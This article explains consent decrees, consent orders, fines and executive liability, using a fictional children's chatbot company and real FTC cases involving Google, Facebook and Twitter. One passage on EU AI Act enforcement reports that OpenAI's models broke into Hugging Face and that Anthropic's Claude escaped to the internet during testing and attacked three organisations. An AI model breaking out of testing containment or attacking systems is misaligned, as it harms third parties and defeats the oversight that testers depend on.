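# Consent decrees, fines and executive liability as tools against technology firms and AI companies

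## How authorities act against a company after a failure

Consent decrees, fines and executive liability are legal tools that public authorities use against companies that have broken the law. A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so a company that breaks it is in contempt of court. A consent order is a settlement that an agency issues as its own order, without a judge, and a company that breaks it faces civil penalties. A civil penalty, commonly called a fine, is money that a company or person pays to the state as punishment under non-criminal law. Executive liability means that a director or officer can be personally fined, banned from running companies or, in criminal cases, imprisoned. American authorities have used these tools for decades against banks, carmakers, aircraft makers and technology firms, and they and European authorities are now starting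 to use them against companies that build artificial intelligence.

A decree or order governs what a company does from then on, while a fine makes it pay for what it has already done. Executive liability holds the people who ran the company personally responsible, although companies often pay their executives' legal costs. A single case can lead to all three.

Several other measures resemble these tools. People harmed by a company can sue it themselves and keep the damages. Licensing requires a company, such as a drug maker, to get permission before it sells anything. A recall takes a dangerous product off the market, sometimes without any finding that the maker did wrong. Companies also make voluntary promises, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How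 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

A voluntary promise carries no penalty of its own, but breaking one can still lead to a legal case. American law forbids deceiving customers, and a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be violating that law. The law firm Benesch cites Texas, whose attorney general used an ordinary consumer protection statute in 2024 to investigate a healthcare company's claims about a generative AI product.

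### From complaint to order

Suppose a fictional company, Marlow, sells a homework chatbot to American families. It promises on its website to delete children's conversations after thirty days, but it keeps them and trains its next model on them. The chatbot then repeats a classmate's medical history to a boy in Ohio. His mother complains to the Ohio attorney general, the state's chief law officer, and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

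Neither has to act on the complaint. Cases also begin with reports from the press or former employees, or with a company's own disclosure, which the law sometimes requires. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), a New York law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report incidents of critical harm within 72 hours of discovery.

If the FTC's staff take up the matter, they usually investigate in private. The FTC (2025) described the next steps in a memo on its powers. In consumer protection cases, the staff use a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena and can require documents, testimony, physical objects and written answers to questions. Marlow can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If they decline and Marlow still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance.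 Marlow risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court's order.

Ohio's attorney general can also send a company a demand. Reuters (2026) reported that many companies first learn of trouble through such a demand or subpoena from a single state, while others first hear from outside lawyers that a coalition of states is already at work.

The FTC's commissioners may bring a case once they have "reason to believe" that Marlow has broken the law, a standard well short of proof. Marlow can then settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability and gives up its right to have a court review the order. The FTC publishes the proposed order for comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final.

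If Marlow contests the complaint, an administrative law judge at the agency holds a hearing much like a trial. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, who also issued the complaint, and Marlow can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can also skip its own process and ask a federal court for an injunction. Ohio would sue in court from the start, and a settlement there could become a consent decree.

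A first breach of the general ban on deception carries no federal civil penalty. The FTC can ask a court for one when a company violates an order it is already under, knowingly violates one of the agency's trade rules, breaks one of the narrower statutes that carry penalties, or knowingly copies a practice the FTC has condemned in a litigated case against someone else. Marlow could be fined for a first violation because the federal children's privacy law is one of those narrower statutes. If it had broken the same promise to adults, its first FTC case might well have ended in an order without a fine.

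It has also become harder for the FTC to get money back for customers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency's power to seek injunctions in court does not extend to restitution or to disgorgement, an order to give up what a company gained by breaking the law. One remaining option is to finish the administrative case, wait for any appeals to end, and then sue for redress. The FTC must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

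The FTC or the state can name Marlow's chief executive as a defendant alongside the company. If the chief executive told staff to destroy chat logs after the demand arrived, federal prosecutors could open a criminal case. They might make a deferred prosecution agreement with the company, in which they file a criminal charge and later drop it if Marlow meets set conditions.

### Civil, criminal and administrative liability

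In a civil case, the authority sues in court and must show that its version of events is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. A company that loses must pay money or obey a court order. Nobody goes to prison for losing a civil case, but people can be jailed for defying the resulting order.

Only prosecutors can bring a criminal case, and they must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. They usually also have to prove a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, which is difficult in a large company where many people each knew a little. The penalty on conviction is a fine for a company and may include prison for an executive.

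An agency establishes administrative liability in its own proceedings, and courts review its decision on appeal. American agencies generally apply the same more-likely-than-not standard as civil courts, and appeal judges defer to the agency's findings of fact. Companies have long objected that the same body investigates, accuses and decides.

The Supreme Court has partly agreed with them. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, could not impose fines for securities fraud in-house, because the Constitution gives defendants a right to a jury in such cases. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the follow-up ruling of June 2026, which concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC had fined four telephone carriers over their handling of customers' location data: roughly $80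 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint.

The Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one, but on the ground that FCC fines are not binding, which makes them weaker than they looked. A carrier can decline to pay, without interest or further penalty, until the Justice Department proves the whole case from scratch to a jury. The Congressional Research Service suggests that companies may now refuse more often, and that the Justice Department, which has its own budget and priorities, may sometimes choose not to sue.

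In Europe, by contrast, the European Commission and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can fine companies without first going to court. A company that wants to contest the fine must then appeal to a court or tribunal.

### Who can act

The FTC covers most of the American economy, with exceptions that include banks and common carriers. Its powers are civil. It can seek injunctions and, in some cases, penalties, and it monitors compliance with all its orders. The president could remove a commissioner only for cause until June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so the FTC's willingness to pursue a particular company now depends more directly on the White House.

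The US Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes, which no regulator can do itself. It also brings civil suits, and under many statutes only the department can go to court to collect another agency's fine.

State attorneys general are the most numerous American enforcers. Every state and the District of Columbia authorizes its attorney general to enforce consumer protection law, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026), the material for a Harvard Law School course. These officials can demand evidence before suing and can act alone or in coalitions. *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026), from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying "if they're not going to do it, we'll do it," and links a rise in state investigations to the federal government's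 retreat from areas such as consumer finance.

Some states have added powers specific to AI. According to Orrick, New York's attorney general can sue a frontier developer that fails to file required reports or makes false statements, for $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Each European Union member state has a data protection authority, which enforces the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The authority can order a company to stop using personal data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company operating in several member states deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main European base, which for many American technology firms is Ireland.

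The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission says it can request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Officials prefer to start with what they call technical compliance dialogues and to use the formal powers only when those are not enough.

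The first such case is now under way. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

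Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but in the Commission's terms it was still the stage before one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that unnamed people told Bloomberg formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies, and neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. A formal case would immediately face a legal difficulty, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts doubted that the Act extends that far.

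Ofcom enforces the UK's Online Safety Act and has the strongest formal powers of these regulators. *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Bristows, lists powers to enter and audit premises, interview staff and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Senior managers can face personal liability in some circumstances. Ofcom can also ask a court for business disruption measures, such as an order requiring advertisers to withdraw from a service. GRC Report notes that Ofcom has opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that users obtained from its AI chatbot. Separately, Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted the first of its quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content.

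### What enforcement is meant to achieve

Authorities use consent decrees, fines and executive liability to deter other companies from similar failures, to correct the company that failed, and to repair the harm. Ofcom's *Online safety enforcement guidance*, for instance, lists promoting compliance and deterrence among the regulator's reasons for acting. A tool can achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

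In one of its smaller cases, in September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The site now has age checks, though the investigation may have prompted this as much as the fines did. The fines compensated no one. It is hard to know whether they deterred anyone, because any deterrence happens inside companies that the regulator never visits. Ofcom oversees more than 100,000 companies and, by GRC Report's count, had fined them a little over £6 million in total under the online safety regime.

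In Marlow's case, too, different penalties would serve different aims. A large fine might deter its competitors but would not help the child whose medical history was exposed. An order to delete the conversations, and the model Marlow trained on them, would correct the company's conduct and undo some of the harm, but a rival might still decide that a year's head start was worth the risk of a similar order.

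### Why most cases end in settlement

Most enforcement cases against companies never reach a verdict. A trial is expensive for the company and makes internal emails and executives' testimony public. Settling gives the company a known cost and lets it negotiate the wording of the order it must follow. Settlements usually include no admission or finding of fact, which is important when private plaintiffs are waiting to sue over the same events.

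Companies also have to keep dealing with the authority afterwards. The telephone carriers told the Supreme Court that they had paid the FCC first and appealed later because no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". This did not persuade the Court, but it plausibly describes how regulated companies behave.

An authority that settles gets an order sooner, uses less staff time and avoids the risk of losing. Losing can be costly. In 2023 Washington State's attorney general was ordered to pay $4.2 million in fees in a consumer case, according to a news report on Open Casebook's reading list. An authority can also bargain for terms that a judge might not have imposed after a trial, such as years of outside audits.

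A settlement before trial benefits outsiders less than the parties, because it leaves the authority's allegations unproven and sets no precedent for cases against other companies. If the classmate's parents sued Marlow for damages after it settled with the FTC, they would have to prove for themselves that the company had kept the conversations.

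## What a consent decree is and how it binds a company

An ordinary settlement is a contract. If one side breaks it, the other has to sue and prove the breach before a judge who may be new to the dispute. A consent decree is stronger because it is also a court order. *Consent Decree*, a legal encyclopedia entry by Lehman and Phelps, explains that the defendant agrees to take specific actions without admitting fault, and that the court keeps jurisdiction to make sure it does. If the company breaks the terms, the authority goes back to that court and has to prove only the breach, not the original wrongdoing.

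A consent order comes from an agency instead of a judge. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.32 Agreement* (2022), one of the FTC's rules, gives a consent order the same force as an order that follows a full hearing. A consent order normally binds the company as soon as the FTC serves it, whereas an order against a company that fought and lost usually takes effect after 60 days.

Lawyers and journalists often call both documents consent decrees, and the FTC uses both.

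| | Consent decree | Consent order |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A judge | An agency, such as the FTC |
| Who enforces it | The court that issued it, at the authority's request | A federal court, after the government sues over a breach |
| What a breach costs | Contempt sanctions, which can include fines, compensation and, for individuals, jail | For FTC orders, civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation and further court orders |
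| Who can change it | The court | The agency |

### What an FTC order contains

Google's first privacy settlement with the FTC has the usual parts of a consent order. In 2010 Google launched a social network, Buzz, through Gmail. The FTC alleged that Google enrolled people in some Buzz features even after they had declined to join, and that it did not adequately warn those who joined that Buzz would by default reveal whom they emailed most. Google settled, and the order took effect in October 2011.

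The order first bans Google from misrepresenting how it protects personal information, including why it collects the information and how much control users have over it. Deceiving users was already illegal, so the ban added little to Google's duties, but it meant Google could be fined the next time.

The order also requires a comprehensive privacy programme, which no earlier FTC order had done. Google has to put named employees in charge, identify risks to users' privacy, and design and test controls for those risks. Every two years an independent assessor, whom Google pays, examines the programme and reports on whether it works. Google must keep records relevant to its compliance and give them to the FTC on request. Facebook accepted a similar order in 2012.

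FTC orders usually last twenty years, and under their standard wording that period starts again if the government sues over a breach. Google closed Buzz within weeks after the FTC's order about it took effect, but the order still binds the company in 2026.

Google did not admit breaking the law. FTC rules allow a settlement to state that signing it is not an admission of a violation, though the company must still concede the facts that give the agency authority over it. Under the same rules, the FTC's complaint can help to interpret the order, but no understanding outside the written documents can change its terms. A company therefore cannot excuse a breach by citing an informal assurance from the FTC's staff.

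### Why a first violation usually brings no fine

The FTC Act broadly bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. The FTC defines a deceptive practice as one involving a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and an unfair practice as one causing substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The usual justification for not fining a first violation is that a company could break such broad rules without clear warning. An order provides that warning, and section 5(l) of the Act penalises companies that disobey it.

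The maximum civil penalty under section 5(l) is $53,088 per violation (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1.98 Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). It normally rises with inflation every January. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget director, canceled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of price data for October 2025. A federal court sets the penalty, so the Supreme Court's recent limits on fines that agencies impose in-house do not affect section 5(l).

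The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Under the statute, each violation is a separate offence, and so is each day of a continuing failure to obey. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted this statute in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co* (1975) and decided that a bakery company could owe daily penalties for as long as it kept businesses that its consent order had forbidden it to buy.

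Counting violations this way can produce absurdly large maximum penalties, which judges do not have to impose. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc*, a Third Circuit case, a magazine publisher had mailed out imitation cheques and bonds in breach of a consent order. The trial judge counted each of the 17,940,521 letters as a violation. At today's maximum, the penalty could have reached about $952 billion. The judge set it at $1.75 million, just under ten cents a letter.

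Until 2021 the FTC could partly make up for the lack of a fine for a first violation by asking courts to make companies repay their customers. It relied on section 13(b) of the Act, which allows a court to grant a permanent injunction. Most courts accepted that this power included the power to order repayment. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* dates the end of this consensus to 2019, when the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned its own precedent.

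The dispute reached the Supreme Court through Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a district court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the justices ruled unanimously for Tucker. They reasoned that an injunction governs future conduct and does not undo past gains. Congress had also passed section 19, which provides the slower route of finishing an administrative case and then suing for redress. The justices reasoned that its conditions would have been pointless if the FTC could avoid them by going straight to court. The FTC objected that section 19 was inadequate for consumers, and the justices replied that this was a matter for Congress.

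The FTC can still recover large sums when a company breaks one of the narrower consumer statutes. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, cited a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon under a law on online subscriptions, with more than $1.5 billion going to consumers.

### Google's breach of the Buzz order

The government accused Google of breaking the Buzz order less than a year after it took effect. Apple's Safari browser blocked most third-party cookies by default. Advertisers use these small files to follow people from site to site. Google told Safari users that the browser's default settings already opted them out of its targeted advertising. In an August 2012 complaint, the government alleged that Google had used hidden code to get around the block and place its advertising cookie. Google's defenders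 replied that its statement to users had been true when the company wrote it and that Apple had later changed how Safari worked.

Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then a record penalty for violating an FTC order, but denied violating the order. It also agreed to run a system that deleted the cookies until February 2014, and then to report to the FTC. This settlement needed a federal court's approval, which makes it a consent decree rather than a consent order like the Buzz settlement.

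Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, asked Judge Susan Illston to reject the deal. It wanted a larger penalty, an admission of liability and a longer injunction. Illston presumed that a settlement negotiated in good faith was fair unless the group could show otherwise, and she found that it had not. She saw no need for a longer injunction because the Buzz order still applied.

The $22.5 million penalty equaled about four hours of Google's 2012 revenue, which was about $50 billion, or roughly $5.7 million an hour. It was far below what the law could have allowed if each affected user had counted as a violation. At today's maximum per violation, 424 violations are enough to reach $22.5 million, and Safari had many millions of users.

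### Contempt of court

A judge can hold a company that breaches a consent decree in civil or criminal contempt. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance or compensate people harmed by the breach. If Marlow, the fictional chatbot company, had agreed in a consent decree to delete children's conversations and then kept them, a judge could fine it $100,000 a day until it deleted them. The authority would have to prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, but would not have to show that Marlow meant to disobey.

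Criminal contempt punishes deliberate disobedience, which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt. An injunction also binds officers and employees who know about it. A chief executive who told staff to ignore the decree could personally be held in contempt and jailed.

A court can still make a company that breaks a decree compensate its customers, because contempt does not depend on section 13(b). The *AMG* ruling prevents the court from ordering repayment under that section for the original deception. Old decrees can still lead to contempt proceedings. In January 2026, as Mufarrige noted, the FTC asked a court to hold a group of payment processors in contempt for what it called systematic violations of a 2015 order.

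### Orders too vague to enforce

A judge can punish a company for disobeying an order only if the order makes clear what the company had to do. The leading case on FTC orders involved LabMD, a small medical testing company. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file of patients' personal information. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. LabMD, which had stopped operating by then, persuaded the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to suspend the order while it appealed.

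In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's data security order against LabMD. The judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's poor security had been an unfair practice, and objected only to the remedy. They said the order did not tell LabMD to stop any specific practice but held it to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in WilmerHale, *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*, 2018). The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), which often opposes regulators in court, explained that the FTC could never have shown by clear and convincing evidence that LabMD had fallen short of such a standard.

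The judges imagined how the FTC would enforce the order. The FTC would tell a trial judge that LabMD's programme lacked some safeguard, and LabMD would produce an expert who considered the safeguard unnecessary. If the judge sided with the FTC, the judge would in effect be adding a term to the order after LabMD had supposedly broken it. After enough such hearings, the judge would be running LabMD's business.

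The ruling was potentially very disruptive. JD Supra's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Significantly Restrains FTC's Remedial Powers* points out that the FTC had used similar language in its data security settlements since a 2002 case against the drug maker Eli Lilly, and in privacy settlements such as Facebook's. Unlike LabMD, those companies had waived their right to contest the orders, but they could still argue that the clause was too vague for the government to prove a breach. The ruling binds only the federal courts of Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the FTC took it seriously and in 2019 began listing specific safeguards in its data security orders, such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training.

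More specific orders are easier to enforce but cover fewer risks. According to Alston & Bird (2018), the court thought that the FTC could have ordered LabMD to prevent employees from installing outside software on company computers. That order would not have covered a stolen laptop or a weak password. Marlow's regulators would face the same choice. A judge can easily tell whether the company has deleted every child's conversation within thirty days, while an order to provide "reasonable protections for children" would cover more dangers but leave far more room for dispute about what it requires.

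### Changing or ending a decree

A decree can outlast the circumstances that led to it, so some settlements specify in advance when an obligation can end. Under a 2025 settlement over children's privacy, Disney has to check that every video it puts on YouTube carries the right label for children's content. Mufarrige explained that Disney can stop if YouTube adopts adequate age verification.

A company that wants to change a consent decree has to persuade the court. For decades it had to meet a test from a 1932 case about meatpackers, which required "a clear showing of grievous wrong" arising from new and unforeseen conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) replaced this with a more flexible test for decrees that reform public institutions. In that case, Massachusetts officials had agreed to build a jail with single cells for people awaiting trial.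 The number of inmates then grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells.

The Court held that the party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. A change in the facts may be enough if it makes the decree much more burdensome, unworkable or harmful to the public. A party that expected the change when it signed has a much harder case to make, and must show that it agreed in good faith and made a reasonable effort to comply. Any modification must address only the problem that the change created, so the sheriff could not use overcrowding to renegotiate the whole decree.

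At first it was unclear whether companies could use the more flexible *Rufo* test. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found that lower courts disagreed about how far it applied beyond institutional reform. The federal appeals court in Washington had already applied it in 1995 to the antitrust decree that broke up the telephone company AT&T. An AI developer might argue under this test that a decree written for one kind of model had become unworkable for the next. The authority would probably reply that everyone had expected the technology to change.

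The FTC can change or cancel its own consent orders without a judge's approval. In December 2025, after a change of administration, it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Consent orders are therefore more exposed to politics than consent decrees, which only a court can lift before they expire.

### Borderline cases

A court order is a consent decree if a judge enters terms that both sides have agreed to, whatever the document is called. Google's Safari settlement, for example, was a consent decree titled "stipulated order for permanent injunction". An injunction that a judge imposes after a trial is not a consent decree, although violating it is also contempt.

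A settlement can end a lawsuit without becoming a consent decree. If the judge dismisses the case without making the terms part of the order or keeping jurisdiction over them, a later breach is normally a matter of contract law. State attorneys general also use assurances of voluntary compliance, whose effect varies by state. In New York, for example, a breach counts as initial evidence that the company broke the underlying law, and the company must then rebut it.

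The weakest arrangement is a promise to a regulator that has no court order or penalty clause behind it. Suppose Marlow writes to Ohio's attorney general promising to delete children's conversations within thirty days, and the attorney general countersigns the letter and closes the inquiry. The letter is neither a consent decree nor a consent order. Breaking the promise would not be contempt, because no court ordered Marlow to keep it, and section 5(l) would not apply, because the FTC has issued no order.

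The promise could still have legal force. Ohio gave up its inquiry in return, so the letter may be a contract that the state can ask a court to enforce. If Marlow also made the promise to its customers, breaking it could be deceptive. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, signed out of court, raises similar questions. Ohio would first have to show that Marlow's letter was binding and that the company had broken it. If the state won an injunction, Marlow would risk contempt only for what it did after the injunction.

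## Facebook and Twitter under federal privacy orders

Twitter's first consent order with the FTC took effect in 2011 and Facebook's in 2012. The government later accused both companies of breaking their orders, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and Twitter $150 million. The orders, many court filings and parts of the outside assessors' reports are public, so anyone can follow both companies for more than a decade after they first settled.

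### Facebook's 2012 order

The FTC's eight-count complaint against Facebook alleged, among other things, that the company had misled users about its privacy settings, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020). When a member of the public urged the FTC to fine Facebook, the agency (2012) replied that only a breach of the order could lead to a fine.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) had the same main parts as Google's Buzz order and added two specific rules. Facebook had to give users a prominent explanation, separate from its privacy policy, and get their express consent before sharing their restricted information with an outside company in a way that materially exceeded their privacy settings. After a user deleted information or closed an account, Facebook also had to ensure within thirty days that third parties could no longer get that information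 from its servers.

Under an exception to the consent rule, Facebook did not need a user's consent if another user who could already see the information started the sharing, as long as the sharing did not materially exceed what the first user's settings allowed. At the time, people who installed an app on Facebook could give it their friends' data as well as their own.

As under Google's order, an independent assessor had to examine Facebook's privacy programme every two years. The FTC had to approve the assessor, but it automatically received only the first report. Facebook kept the later ones and had to hand them over within ten days if the FTC asked.

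### What the assessor reported

In 2014 an academic began using a personality quiz app to collect Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. About 270,000 people installed the app, but it also collected their friends' data, affecting as many as 87 million people in total. Facebook learned of this in late 2015, according to MIT Technology Review. The public learned the details in March 2018, when a whistleblower came forward.

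Facebook's assessor was the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Its report covering February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' information. The privacy advocacy group EPIC obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request soon after the scandal broke (EPIC, 2018). PwC's conclusion repeated, almost word for word, the statement that the 2012 order required the assessor to certify.

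When the report became public, it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC, its assessor, about Cambridge Analytica. PwC had either approved the programme without knowing about its most serious failure or approved it despite knowing.

### Why an assessment is not an audit

FTC officials had described these reviews as audits, and one predicted that each might take six months. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray compared such descriptions with the redacted reports on Google and Facebook. Gray was a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society and had previously worked at the FTC.

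She found that Google's assessor had looked for some evidence of only seven things, such as a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for identifying risks. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had published a privacy policy, trained some of its employees and given managers a form to complete when a privacy issue arose. The redacted 2012 report was 22 pages long, for a company with 30,000 employees. It covered the period when Google allegedly circumvented Safari's cookie block, but the unredacted text does not mention this.

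Google and Facebook had both chosen a kind of review called an attestation, in which a company's managers describe its controls and choose the criteria for judging them. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether the managers' statements are accurate. Accountants class this as a type of audit, but most people expect an auditor to measure a company against criteria set by someone else. In an example Gray quotes from a security expert, an assessor checks that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up access with a weak one.

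An attestation is therefore poor at finding problems that managers have overlooked or would rather not mention. Gray points out that most FTC privacy cases arise from oversights and inadequate disclosure rather than deliberate wrongdoing. An assessor could accurately report that Facebook had a procedure for supervising outside apps without finding out where the developers sent the data.

Gray worked only from public documents, so the assessors may have done more than those documents showed. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had studied the same kind of report and reached a similar view. He found that many policymakers wrongly believed the assessments were as rigorous as a formal audit.

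The FTC did not have to accept weak assessments. It could demand the documents behind them, and in 2017 it brought a penalty case against Upromise, a college savings service, partly because the company's assessments were too narrow. Gray suggested that the FTC hire and direct the assessors itself, with the companies paying.

### The 2019 settlement

The government sued Facebook in July 2019 and filed a settlement the same day. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged breaches of the 2012 order: misrepresenting how far users could control their data, misrepresenting what Facebook made accessible to third parties, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. Its 2018 revenue was nearly $56 billion, according to MPR News (2019), so the $5 billion penalty was about 33 days of revenue, compared with four hours of Google's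 revenue for its Safari penalty.

The settlement also reduced Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's control over privacy. A new privacy committee of the board would approve the compliance officers, and only the committee could remove them (FTC, 2019). Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company as a whole does. Anyone who signs a false certification risks personal civil and criminal penalties. The assessor must now gather and sample evidence independently, which addresses Gray's main objection.

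The commissioners voted three to two to approve the settlement. According to the FTC's later summary, the dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, argued that it would neither fix the problems behind the violations nor deter new ones. Chopra traced the violations to Facebook's advertising business, which gives the company an incentive to collect data, and objected that the settlement left that business intact. He also criticised the settlement's broad release, which covered earlier breaches of the 2012 order that the FTC might not yet have discovered. Slaughter would have preferred to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg.

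The majority replied that the FTC could not reasonably have expected to win more in court. This claim is hard to test, because a trial might have produced a smaller penalty but would also have put Facebook's executives on the witness stand. Shareholders later sued Facebook's directors over the affair.

### The attempt to tighten Facebook's order

The new assessor was more critical than PwC had been. It reported deficiencies in how the company, by then renamed Meta, was carrying out the settlement, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025). In May 2023 the FTC cited this report when it required Meta to explain why the agency should not tighten the order.

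The FTC wanted to stop Meta from using minors' data to target advertising or feed its algorithms, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. The agency also wanted to bar Meta from launching new products until an assessor had confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. Such a pause could cost a company that constantly changes its products far more than a fine.

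Meta replied that the FTC could not change a settlement without the company's consent, and that the power to modify orders was not a way of enforcing them. At a hearing in November 2024, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson asked Meta's lawyer how the order should be enforced if Meta had broken it, and whether that meant contempt proceedings in court (FTC, 2024).

Whether the FTC could change Facebook's privacy terms without a judge depended on the structure of the 2019 settlement. A five-page court order imposed the $5 billion penalty and required Facebook to consent to a new FTC order. That FTC order contained the privacy terms, and the parties attached it to the court order as "Attachment A". If the attachment was only an agency order, the FTC could argue that it was free to change the terms, but if it was also part of the court order, Meta could argue that only a judge could do so.

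Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement in 2020, ruled that the attachment was not part of his order and that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's proceeding. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed him. It relied heavily on his 2020 opinion, in which he had described the attached terms as obligations that his order imposed and had warned Facebook of a harsher penalty if it broke them. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the FTC could make its changes.

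Meta had also challenged the FTC's proceeding on constitutional grounds. In March 2024 the D.C. Circuit refused to halt it while Meta appealed, and found that none of the company's five arguments was likely to succeed, Fortune (2024) reported. The dispute over jurisdiction was still going on 12 November 2026, when Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that the court alone had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The changes the FTC proposed three and a half years earlier still do not bind Meta.

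State attorneys general have meanwhile obtained other protections for minors. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to pay $17 billion and limit how young people use its apps. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* that the limits include a two-hour daily cap for users under 18. The states reached this settlement a few days into a trial, without reopening an old order.

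### Twitter's two orders

Twitter's first order, in 2011, was about security. The FTC alleged that hackers had twice gained administrative control of the service in 2009. In the first attack, the hacker used an automated tool to guess an employee's weak password, and someone later used Barack Obama's account to offer his followers a chance to win free petrol. The order banned Twitter from misleading users about how it protected their information, and required a security programme and an outside assessment every two years for ten years.

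In May 2022 the government accused Twitter of breaking this order. Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and, according to the complaint, let advertisers use them to target ads from 2013 to 2019. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, about 11 days of its 2021 revenue, and to accept a new twenty-year order, which EPIC (2026) describes as a renewal of the 2011 order.

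The alleged violations continued for six years while Twitter was subject to regular assessments. But the assessors mainly examined how well Twitter protected data from intruders, and might never have asked how its advertising staff used phone numbers.

Three months after the settlement, much broader accusations against Twitter became public. Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had been Twitter's head of security until the company fired him in January 2022, had sent a disclosure to the FTC, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order, that about half of its employees had access to sensitive live systems, and that many of its servers ran outdated software. He told the Senate that the FTC was not equipped to oversee large technology companies and that it let them assess their own compliance.

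Twitter said Zatko's account was full of inaccuracies and that it had fired him for poor performance. No court has ruled whether he was right. If he was, assessments every two years had failed for a decade to make Twitter confront serious security problems, and the FTC needed an insider to tell it about them.

### The dispute after Musk's purchase

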